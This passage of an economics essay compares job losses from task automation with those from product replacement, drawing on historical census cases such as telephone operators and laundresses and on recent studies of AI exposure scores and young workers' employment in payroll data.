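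A defender of the task view could reply that none of these cases needs a second channel. A task model can easily let customers compete with workers and machines for each task, as the comparison between c + wh and p does. It can also cover new products by treating a lesson and a chatbot as two ways of producing help with algebra, and prevention as a cheaper way to produce a warm house. Agrawal and colleagues have shown that a formal model can include tasks that depend on one another.

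This is right in theory. Hampole and colleagues' model already separates the direct replacement of labor in a task from the indirect effects of growth and reallocation, and economists could extend it further. Nobody has found a kind of displacement that a sufficiently broad task model couldn't describe.

However, the extended model has to include products as well as tasks to explain why a bookkeeper loses her job when a tutoring company loses its pupils. This brings back the distinction between the two channels, as a difference between a change in how a product is made and a change in which product people choose.

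The wider model also needs data that hardly anyone collects, such as how many hours people spend on their own tax returns and which service they would otherwise have bought. Without such data, researchers use the tasks in paid jobs instead, so the public usually sees the narrower version of the model.

### Three questions for sorting a case

Three questions help decide which channel a case belongs to: who adopts the technology, whether the old producer survives, and whether the old tasks still occur anywhere. "Customer" here means whoever pays. The Financial Times' *What the AI ‘jobpocalypse’ narrative misses* gives the example of newspapers, whose business the internet undermined through online advertising and search engines. Journalists could lose their jobs when advertisers left, even at papers whose readers stayed.

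| Case | Who adopts it? | Does the old producer survive? | Do the old tasks still occur? | Closest channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing software | Employer | Yes | Yes, software does them | Task automation |
| A motor on each machine | Employer | Yes, if it rebuilds | Most do, but not tending the shaft | Task automation |
| Self-checkout | Employer | Yes | Yes, shoppers do many of them | Task automation |
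| Mobile banking | Bank and customers | The bank does, but many branches don't | Partly, customers do them | Mixed |
| Washing machine | Customer | Often not | Yes, households do them | Product replacement |
| Boiler sensor | Customer | Yes, but with less work | Less often | Product replacement |
| Chatbot instead of a tutor | Customer | Only if enough pupils stay | Explaining does, scheduling doesn't | Product replacement |

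Who adopts the technology affects how much warning workers get, and whether the old producer survives affects how many kinds of worker lose their jobs. If the old tasks are still part of somebody's paid job, a displaced worker may be able to move into that job, as a billing clerk might move to checking automated bills. If the tasks have moved into people's homes or disappeared, she needs different work.

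The questions don't settle every case. Banks chose to offer mobile banking apps and could decide how quickly to close branches (Brazil's government-owned banks kept theirs open), but they couldn't make customers visit.

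## How often and how fast each channel ended jobs in the past

Bank tellers are only one occupation, and a complete list of occupations allows a less selective comparison of the channels. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) checked which of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census had disappeared by 2010. He could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. Other occupations ended because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because technology made the service obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

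Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that, in the other two groups, 32 occupations were lost to falling demand and five to obsolescence. Bessen's discussion of the count gives an example of each but no totals, so these two numbers are less certain than the first. If they are right, 38 of the 271 occupations, or 14%, disappeared in 60 years, and new technology was the main cause of six of those losses.

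Obsolescence is close to product replacement, since people stopped sending telegrams when they had a better way to reach each other. Falling demand is a broader category, because people may also give up a service when their incomes or tastes change. The count suggests that product replacement ended more occupations than automation did, but the clearest comparison, five occupations ended by obsolescence and one by automation, is too small to support a general rule.

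### Why the sorting is open to dispute

The census changes its list of occupations every decade. To follow occupations over time, Bessen used a mapping by IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that makes censuses comparable. When an occupation becomes very small, the mapping folds it into a broader group, so he looked at every 1950 occupation with a new name or a new group and judged why each one had shrunk. Someone else could have judged several of them differently.

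Elevator operators are a debatable case of jobs lost to automation. Bessen doesn't count self-service as automation. He argues that an airline ticket kiosk shifts work from the agent to the traveler without necessarily reducing the amount of labor. Elevator passengers also do part of the operator's job when they press the button. The case for calling the switch to self-service elevators automation is that the machine does the rest, including stopping level with the floor and working the doors.

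Telegraph operators could go in either group. The telephone took away many of their customers, but teleprinters also reduced the skilled labor in each telegram by letting typists send messages without knowing Morse code. Boardinghouses are even harder to classify. Lodgers may have left because they could afford homes of their own, or because household appliances made it easier to live without a landlady who cooked and cleaned. The second explanation would make this a case of product replacement.

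A more serious limitation is that disappearance is a narrow measure of job loss. The occupations Bessen names were already small in 1950. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 97,000 elevator operators, 36,000 telegraph operators and 30,000 boardinghouse keepers that year, together less than 0.3% of the labor force. The 375,000 telephone operators outnumbered all three combined. Automation later took most of the telephone operators' work, but a few operators remained in 2010, so the occupation doesn't count as one that automation ended.

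The employment identity helps explain why automation rarely eliminates an entire occupation. A machine usually leaves some tasks to people, so the number of workers per unit sold falls without reaching zero. If customers abandon the product, however, units sold can fall to almost nothing, and the need for every task falls with them. Product replacement may therefore end more occupations than automation does, even in a period when automation eliminates more jobs.

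### Telephone operators, one city at a time

The best evidence on how quickly automation can eliminate jobs comes from the telephone industry. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies how AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, replaced operators with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940.

Before then, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. This became harder as the network grew, because each new subscriber was another person everyone else might call. Under the new system, each turn of the dial on a customer's telephone sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they completed the circuit. This was task automation because the telephone company decided to adopt the system and went on selling the same calls, although customers now did a little of the work.

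In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. AT&T hired mostly from this group. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so a much larger share of women held the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14% of white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as operators at some time between 1910 and 1940.

The change was abrupt in each place. A telephone company spent two or three years getting permission from regulators, installing equipment and handing out dial telephones. It then took a few minutes to cut the wires to the old switchboard and connect the new machines. Feigenbaum and Gross dated these "cutovers" from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched.

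They then compared changes in cities that had switched with changes in cities that hadn't, allowing for differences in population. This comparison would mislead if companies had automated where the job market was strong, but population explained the timing far better than anything else they measured, and some of the remaining variation looks close to chance. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar factory town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939.

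After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50–80%. The cutover eliminated nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women in the city.

Cheaper production had protected weavers' jobs, but it didn't protect telephone operators'. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after a cutover to dialing, citing the cost of the new equipment, so customers had no price cut to respond to. Dialing also saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, too little to make other firms expand. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) cite automatic switching as a case in which automation sharply reduced demand for labor, and contrast it with tools that take over only a few of a job's tasks. Companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and they preferred older, more experienced women for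 this work. Young women's share of operators in the telephone industry fell from 68% in 1920 to 28% in 1940.

### What happened to the operators

To learn what happened to the women who lost these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in two censuses ten years apart. This was difficult because most women changed their surname when they married, so the researchers used family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch, where descendants had already linked many of the records. They followed about 27,000 operators and compared them with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods. Women with descendants interested in genealogy aren't typical, so the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of women the website tends to miss.

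The table shows how a cutover changed operators' prospects ten years after the first census, relative to operators in cities that kept their switchboards. The last two rows cover only women who were still working.

| Effect of a cutover | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of still being a telephone operator | −8.7 points | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| Chance of still having paid work | −4.2 points | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
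| Chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation | +10.5 points | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |
| Typical pay in the woman's occupation | −5% | −6% | −6% | −4% |

The effect on the chance of being an operator looks small because most operators would have left anyway. Only about a quarter of those in cities without a cutover were still operators ten years later, and a cutover reduced that share by about a third. Older operators had been the most likely to stay, so they had the most to lose. For women over 25, leaving paid work altogether accounts for about half of the displacement. (The estimated effect on employment for those aged 21 to 25 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.)

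The pay figures probably understate the harm. Censuses didn't record wages until 1940, so the researchers assigned each woman the median pay for women in her occupation that year. An operator who became a low-paid junior clerk would be counted as earning the median for clerks. The figures also miss changes between the two censuses. The Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after the cutover, telephone companies had rehired 18 of them and 33 had found jobs in other industries, leaving 27 with neither. Many of those with jobs had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

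Young women who reached working age after a cutover did much better. The share of them with jobs barely changed. Feigenbaum and Gross looked at where they worked instead:

| Occupation | Change in share of young working women after a cutover |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 points |
| Waitresses and other restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlor workers | +0.12 |
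| Office machine operators | +0.05 |

The four gains almost exactly match the loss, although including office and sales clerks, whose numbers didn't clearly change, could change the balance a little. The new jobs were somewhat worse. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but the youngest women moved mainly into restaurant jobs, which paid less.

Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. A doctor, for instance, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, with employers finding new uses for workers whom automation had made available. They found no sign that wages had fallen as employers took on the extra workers, but their data couldn't rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

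The finding that employment held up is also uncertain. The best estimate is a change of 0.03 percentage points in the share of young women with jobs, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.8 points to a gain of about 0.9. The cutovers had removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of all young women, so the data don't quite rule out that none of those jobs were replaced. Employment did fall after cutovers in the cities where the early Great Depression was most severe. New work seems to have replaced the old when employers were hiring generally, so the finding offers little reassurance about automation during a recession.

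### Sudden in each city, slow across the country

The first mechanical telephone switches date from the early 1890s, and AT&T began experimenting with them in 1902. By 1930, 32% of its telephones had dials, and by 1940, 60% did. The last ones changed to dial in 1978.

Automating a telephone operator's main task took most of a century, even though the task was about as narrow and well defined as a task can be. In separate work on why AT&T took so long, Feigenbaum and Gross found that operators were central to the company's system, because nearly everything else it did depended in some way on how it connected calls. AT&T had to adapt both itself and the machines before they could work together. Even then, switches paid for themselves only in larger markets.

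Meanwhile, Americans made more calls. The Census Bureau counted 190,000 telephone operators in 1920, 249,000 in 1930 and 214,000 in 1940, when most AT&T telephones already had dials. The count rose to 375,000 in 1950 and 420,000 in 1970. Some of these operators ran private switchboards at hotels, hospitals and other businesses. For half a century, therefore, one of the most sudden automations on record was not visible in national employment figures. Operator employment collapsed only after 1970, and that collapse made the job a standard example of automation.

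Elevator operators had a similar reprieve. Inventors had built an automatic elevator by 1900, but Americans took another 50 years to feel comfortable in one, Fox News reports. The number of operators grew from 13,000 to 97,000 in that time, then fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. New York may have changed faster. Realtime1960s, a blog that retells the news of the period, quotes a union president's estimate that the city had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. Some passengers were still uneasy then, including young women who refused to board an empty car.

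### How long product replacement took

The same census tables make it possible to time several product replacements. Machine-made clothes in standard sizes replaced dressmakers' made-to-order dresses. Washing machines and commercial laundries replaced laundresses who worked in their clients' homes. Cars replaced horses, which had given blacksmiths much of their work.

A simple measure of speed is the number of years an occupation took to fall to half of its peak. Censuses are ten years apart, so the table gives estimates based on steady change between them. For example, there were 344,000 laundresses in private homes in 1930 and 203,000 in 1940. At a steady rate, their number would have fallen to about 257,000, half of the 1910 peak, in 1936. The real date could be several years earlier or later.

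| Occupation | Closest channel | Peak | Half the peak | Years | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young telephone operators in a city that switched to dial | Task automation | Just before the cutover | Almost at once | About 0–2 | Switches and callers |
| All US telephone operators | Task automation | Still growing in 1970 (420,000) | After 1970 | Unknown | Switches and callers |
| Elevator operators | Task automation | 1950 (97,000) | 1967 | 17 | Automatic controls and passengers |
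| Locomotive firemen | Task automation | 1920 (91,000) | 1956 | 36 | Diesel engines, which need no stoking |
| Dressmakers outside factories | Product replacement | 1910 (467,000) | 1924 | 14 | Clothing factories |
| Blacksmiths and forge workers | Product replacement | 1910 (238,000) | 1935 | 25 | Garages and metal factories |
| Laundresses in private homes | Product replacement | 1910 (513,000) | 1936 | 26 | Households and commercial laundries |
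| Telegraph operators | Mixed | 1920 (75,000) | 1948 | 28 | Telephones and teleprinters |
| Boardinghouse keepers | Unclear | 1910 (165,000) | 1939 | 29 | Lodgers' own homes |

Product replacement did not consistently end jobs faster than automation. Its three clearest cases took between 14 and 26 years, compared with 17 years for elevator operators and 36 for locomotive firemen under automation. The fastest loss came from automation, in cities that switched to dial telephones, but a single city isn't comparable with a whole country. A single dress shop may also have closed overnight when it lost its last customers. Bank teller jobs also declined slowly, falling 44% in the 18 years after 2007.

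Even the 14 years for dressmakers may be too short. The three occupations in the table that women mostly practiced at home or in other people's homes all peaked in 1910, which suggests that the census that year may have counted this kind of work more generously. If we exclude the 1910 census, dressmakers peaked in 1900 at 413,000 and took about 29 years to halve, blacksmiths peaked in 1900 at 220,000 and took about 37 years, and laundresses peaked in 1920 at 375,000 and took about 21 years. Dressmakers are then no longer the fastest of these three product replacements.

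Other causes also contributed to the decline in every row. Railroads lost traffic to trucks and cars while diesel engines were replacing steam, so some locomotive firemen would have lost their jobs anyway. Blacksmiths lost business to factories that made tools and hardware more cheaply, which is closer to automation. Laundresses and dressmakers may have left for better jobs as offices and shops hired more women, which would have been much less painful than losing their customers.

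Some of these replacements also employed many people. The number of laundresses in private homes fell by 437,000 between 1910 and 1950, while laundries and dry cleaners added 330,000 workers. Many families evidently sent their washing out before they bought a machine. By 1940, there were 448,000 car mechanics, nearly twice as many as there were blacksmiths at their peak. The census doesn't show whether the displaced workers took the new jobs. Garage work was probably a more realistic option for a young blacksmith than for one of 60.

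Older product replacements were slow partly because customers had to buy something expensive. A family needed electricity and a washing machine before it could do without a laundress, and a farmer needed a car or tractor before he could do without a blacksmith. Households made these decisions separately over decades, while AT&T could convert a whole city to dial service in one day. An employer that controls an entire service can automate more abruptly than millions of customers can change their habits.

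### What the famous cases leave out

People who write about product replacement usually have more recent examples in mind, such as photographic film, video rental shops, travel agencies and printed newspapers. These examples show that customers can abandon a product, but none provides a clean measure of how quickly people lose their jobs as a result.

Kodak's payroll is a poor measure of jobs in film. The company spun off its chemicals business in 1994, so thousands of people left its payroll without losing their jobs. It also competed with other film manufacturers and would have lost any sales they took from it, even without digital cameras. Travel agencies lost customers to online booking, but in the same years airlines cut the commissions they paid to agents, so a traveler who still used an agent brought in less money. Newspapers lost both readers and advertisers to the internet, and the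 two losses affected different staff at different times.

Video rental is perhaps the clearest of the four cases. The clerks lost their jobs because customers stopped visiting the shops, even though no machine had taken over stocking the shelves. But discs by mail had already drawn customers away before streaming did. Video rental was also a young business, so its customers didn't have the decades of habit that kept people going to bank branches.

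All four became famous because they ended badly. Suppose that 100 products each face a better rival. Ten lose half of their jobs within 10 years, 40 take about 30 years to lose half, and 50 adapt and never do. A writer who wants a vivid example will choose one of the first ten, and readers will conclude that product replacement takes a decade, even though the other 90 products take about 30 years or never lose half of their jobs.

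The well-known examples of task automation, by contrast, are often mild ones. Economists cite weavers and bank tellers because employment held up when people expected it to fall. Comparing them with film and video rental would show a large difference in speed even if the two channels were equally fast on average, because those are among the most severe cases of product replacement.

The occupations in the table aren't a random sample either, since nearly all of them shrank. A fair test would start with every product that faced a better rival and every occupation that faced a machine able to do its work, including those that did not decline. Bessen's list comes closest because it begins with all the occupations of 1950, but it records only whether an occupation disappeared, not how fast it declined.

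## How exposure studies are built and what they have found

Economists have mostly studied AI's effect on jobs by estimating each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up, and then checking whether employment has grown more slowly where exposure is high. AI is too new for them to count the people in each occupation before and after it, as they can with census data for blacksmiths and dressmakers.

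### Scoring one occupation

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method for measuring exposure to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It scores each task in an occupation by whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software built around it, and 0 otherwise. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, both scored the tasks. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores.

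Bank tellers make a convenient example. O*NET OnLine, the website of an occupational database that the US Department of Labor sponsors, lists 29 tasks for them. The table applies the scoring rule to that list. (The scores are illustrative, and another rater might well change a few.)

| Kind of task | Examples | Number of tasks | Score for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling cash and paper | Counting currency, paying out money | 11 | 0 | 0 |
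| Work that needs a link to the bank's systems | Entering transactions, resolving account problems | 13 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Work with text and figures | Writing to customers, computing fees | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| All tasks | | 29 | | 11.5 |

The average is 11.5 ÷ 29, or about 0.40. If every task took the same time and AI halved the time for all 18 exposed tasks, tellers would save 31% of their hours. An average of 0.40 doesn't mean that 40% of tellers would lose their jobs, because job losses would also depend on how the bank used the saved hours, as the history of the cash machine shows.

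Tasks take different amounts of time. If tellers spent 70% of the day handling cash and paper, 25% working in the bank's systems and 5% working with text and figures, their time-weighted exposure would be only 0.18. Eloundou and colleagues partly allow for this by giving an occupation's core tasks more weight than its supplemental ones, and some later researchers weight tasks by estimates of the time they take.

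Eloundou and colleagues found that language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of American workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19%. They did not predict when, or whether, employers would use the models this way.

The International Labour Organization asked workers, rather than a model, to rate tasks. It collected ratings of 2,861 tasks from 1,640 workers in Poland, had experts review them, and trained a model to extend them to other tasks. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combined the resulting scores with employment data from 141 countries. Average exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, where many work in finance. A country with 0.10 more exposure has about 12 times as much use of the chatbot Claude per working-age person. Exposure scores are therefore informative about where people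 use AI, although richer countries with more office workers would probably have adopted it sooner anyway.

### Possible use and actual use

People may not use AI for a task even if it could speed up the work. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a measure called observed exposure, which counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and Claude's records contain enough work-related use of it. A task counts in full if people hand the whole task to Claude, and half if they use Claude as an assistant. Massenkoff and McCrory then weight each task by the share of working time it takes. For example, if a task takes 20% of an occupation's time and the two kinds of use are equally common, it adds 15 percentage points to the occupation's score.

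The gap between possible and observed exposure is large. In computer and mathematical occupations, possible exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry workers reach 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no observed exposure.

Massenkoff and McCrory attribute the gap to limits of the models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for people to check the results. For example, Eloundou and colleagues gave authorizing drug refills the highest exposure score, but Anthropic has no record of Claude doing it. Part of the gap comes from the measure itself, which excludes work that people do with ChatGPT or with specialized legal or medical software. It also counts a task as half at most if people use Claude only as an assistant for it.

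Massenkoff and McCrory checked their scores against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 points lower for an occupation with 10 points more observed exposure, while the 2023 scores alone don't correlate with the projections. This supports the scores only modestly, because it compares one forecast with another. In 2020 there were a quarter fewer tellers than the Bureau had projected, and Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the Bureau's forecasts have added little predictive value beyond extending past trends.

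### How far the choices change the answer

Giving half credit to tasks that need additional software is a convention. With no credit, the tellers' score would drop from 0.40 to 0.17, and with full credit it would rise to 0.62. The choice of credit alone can therefore move tellers from the less exposed half of the scale to the more exposed half.

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) measured how much such choices matter across the economy. They had seven open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, rescore all 18,796 tasks in the database for the AI systems of 2026. In one version, the models also received news reports, research abstracts and information about working conditions. In another, the researchers also adjusted the scores to match Claude's usage records more closely. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations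 with exposure above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need more than the model alone | 2023 scores | 2026 scores | 2026 scores adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| A quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| Half (the usual choice) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Three-quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The same 2023 ratings can therefore support a headline figure of either 5.5 million or 74 million exposed workers. Mouchel and colleagues argue that more evidence about AI cannot settle the choice, because it depends on how much unrealized potential someone wants to count as exposure today.

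Rankings are more stable than totals, but they still change. With half credit, the adjusted scores rank occupations in nearly the same order as the 2023 scores (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be identical). The correlation drops to 0.54 when only tasks that a model can speed up on its own are counted. Even with half credit, some occupations' scores change a lot. General pediatricians fall from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89.

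The older ratings are also poor predictors of which tasks people use AI for among those they mark as feasible. Given two such tasks, only one of which people do with Claude, the 2023 scores can be used to identify that one about 54% of the time, little better than chance. The new scores raise this to 64–67%. But nobody has checked the new ratings against a representative set of human judgments, and the models that produced them are much smaller than the systems whose abilities they were rating. Economists still use the 2023 scores in employment research, including in the best-known study of young workers.

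### From scores to forecasts

A score becomes a forecast when somebody adds assumptions about adoption and savings. The most influential example is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which estimated how much AI would raise productivity over ten years:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu took the share of exposed tasks, about 20%, from the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of the labor cost of a task. Labor is a little over half of total costs, so this saving is about 14.4% of the total cost of a task. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a total productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade.

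Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the estimate. Later in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used other published values in the same framework and got a median estimate of about 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24. Acemoglu's 23% came from research on computer vision, and AI systems have since become far more capable. His method remains useful mainly for showing which assumptions a forecaster has to defend. It predicts productivity, and the same productivity gain could come with more or fewer jobs.

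Some forecasters use task scores to predict which occupations are at risk. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) multiply each task's score by an assumed rate of adoption that rises along an S-shaped curve. Their curve puts adoption in 2030 at about 91% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 69% in New York. An occupation that scores 0.45 before this adjustment scores 0.41 in San Francisco, above their threshold of 0.35 for moderate risk, and 0.31 in New York, below it. They conclude that 93% of the 236 occupations they studied will cross the threshold in San Francisco. That result depends heavily on the assumed curve, and the scores are also rough. Gupta and Kumar identified tasks that need personal contact by looking for words such as "negotiate", so they didn't count consulting with clients to resolve problems.

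A forecast can also correctly predict what a technology will do but misjudge its effect on jobs. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. According to Chicago Booth Review, regulators have now cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and the United States has a shortage of radiologists.

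### What payroll records show

The most closely watched test of exposure scores uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for US employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed set of ADP clients with a combined 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They divide occupations into five groups by 2023 exposure score and track employment in each group by age.

In the November 2025 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed. They compared occupations within the same firm at the same time, so that a firm's general troubles wouldn't count as an effect of AI.

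The 19% in the August 2026 update comes from a simpler calculation. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The same calculation gives a gap of 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened since then. The earlier 16% was calculated differently and can't be compared with the 19%.

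The closest counterpart to the 16% has shrunk to a relative decline of about 7% for the most exposed group. The researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones, and the comparison within firms was sensitive to these changes. With the stricter sample rules of the first version, the decline is about 5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the second most exposed group, the decline is 11–12% under either set of sample rules. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI has caused.

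Few of the affected young workers seem to have been dismissed. They left exposed jobs less often than before, and this decline was at least as large as in other jobs. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employment at these firms grew about 6% overall, and about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations.

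The strongest sign that AI is involved is that employment growth varies with how people use it. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less when the share of Claude use that hands over the whole task was one standard deviation higher. Use of Claude as an assistant shows no such relationship for this age group and is associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. Explanations unrelated to AI would not obviously predict this difference.

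### Rival explanations

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Exposed occupations also tend to be office jobs that people can do from home, and remote work may make employers less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether these factors explained their results by adjusting for each occupation's characteristics.

| Adjustment | Employment growth of 22-to-25-year-olds, most exposed fifth minus least exposed fifth |
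|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Of the three adjustments, the one for education makes the largest difference, and with all three the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the smaller figure is the better one. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above 35%.

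The pandemic also makes the employment data harder to interpret. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 took relative employment below where it started, which a return to normal wouldn't explain.

The gap also looks larger at ADP's clients than in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll data and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points. Their results differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed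 how it weights the survey.

### Studies that find less

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. In employers' records for 21 states, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell about 13% in exposed industries by the end of 2025 and rose about 9% in other industries. Employment of people aged 35 to 44 rose in both sets of industries. The ratio of exposed to other employment fell about 16% for the younger group relative to the older one. In a monthly household survey that runs through September 2026, the relative decline was 12%. But when Meng and Chen weight every combination of occupation and state equally, the household figure shrinks to 2% and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

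They also applied the same exposure scores to earlier recessions. The relative decline for young workers was about 15% after 2001 and 18% after 2008, before language models of this kind existed, so employers evidently cut back on young people in these industries for other reasons too. The recent decline differs in that older workers' employment in exposed industries has held steady or grown slightly, whereas it also fell in the earlier episodes.

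Anthropic found no clear increase in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, compared with workers who have no exposure. The method could miss a difference smaller than about one percentage point. Unemployment figures also leave out young people who give up looking for work or stay in college. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14%, but this result is barely statistically significant. Massenkoff and McCrory also cite an October 2025 finding by Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab that the mix of occupations was changing at an unremarkable pace.

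Studies comparing employers that use AI with those that don't also have conflicting results, even though this comparison should give a clearer answer. According to Meng and Chen, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American firms slowed their hiring of junior staff after adopting AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no additional loss for early-career workers linked to adoption in Denmark. Another study linked the use of Copilot, an AI assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Several independent sources now report that young people in the United States are getting fewer of the exposed jobs, but their estimates of the decline differ, and none establishes that AI caused most of it.

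### Automated tasks or lost customers?

None of these data sets can reliably distinguish a job lost to task automation from one lost because the employer's product lost its customers. That would require sales figures, but payroll records and household surveys cover only workers. ADP also removes the names of its clients, so the researchers can't look up a firm's sales or find out whether it uses AI.

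Comparing exposed and unexposed workers inside the same firm, as Hampole and colleagues do in their within-firm estimate, can miss job losses caused by losing customers. If a tutoring company loses pupils to a chatbot and cuts its tutors and cleaners in the same proportion, the comparison shows no difference between the two groups.

Comparing workers across the whole economy detects more of this, because employment of tutors would fall relative to other occupations, while the lost cleaning jobs would hardly show up among millions. The 19% could therefore include some product replacement. Subtracting the within-firm decline of about 7% does not give a reliable estimate of the effect of lost customers, because firms that employ many exposed workers may also have grown slowly because of interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom. The two figures also come from different calculations.

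A study that follows a fixed set of firms also misses companies that closed after losing their customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, which suggests that closures don't drive the pattern. However, a firm that leaves the sample may have gone bankrupt or just changed its payroll provider.

Usage records can miss cases where AI replaces a whole service. Anthropic's measure includes only work-related use, so it can count a tutor who asks Claude to draft lesson notes but not a pupil who asks Claude about algebra instead of booking a lesson. The exposure scores also don't account for demand for the product.

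The pattern of losses is weak evidence that AI is automating tasks rather than taking companies' customers. Green and colleagues found that when competitors' inventions took business from American companies, the best-paid workers lost the most. The payroll data show no such losses for experienced workers in exposed occupations, and the declines they do show are concentrated where people hand whole tasks to AI. But a company with falling sales may also start by not hiring, which would hurt young applicants first and leave experienced staff in place for a while. Settling the question would take data that track a firm's sales, its use of AI and its individual workers together.

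## Where AI products are replacing older ones so far

Company accounts and web traffic can sometimes show whether an employer's customers have left, which payroll records can't. They allow a partial test of Romero's claim that AI will end whole industries without automating them. Of the industries that writers most often describe as harmed by AI, homework help fits the claim well, while most of the others fit it only partly or don't fit it yet.

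News reports often treat a falling share price as proof that a company is losing customers or cutting jobs, but it mainly reflects what investors expect. Suppose that a company pays out D dollars per share this year, that investors expect the payout to grow at a rate g, and that they want a return of r. A share is then worth

D ÷ (r − g)

If next year's dividend (D) is $6, investors' required return (r) is 10% and expected dividend growth (g) is 4%, a share is worth $100. If investors lower their growth forecast to 2%, the share is worth $75, even if the company has not lost any customers or dismissed any staff.

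| Industry | Share prices | Sales or use | Jobs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
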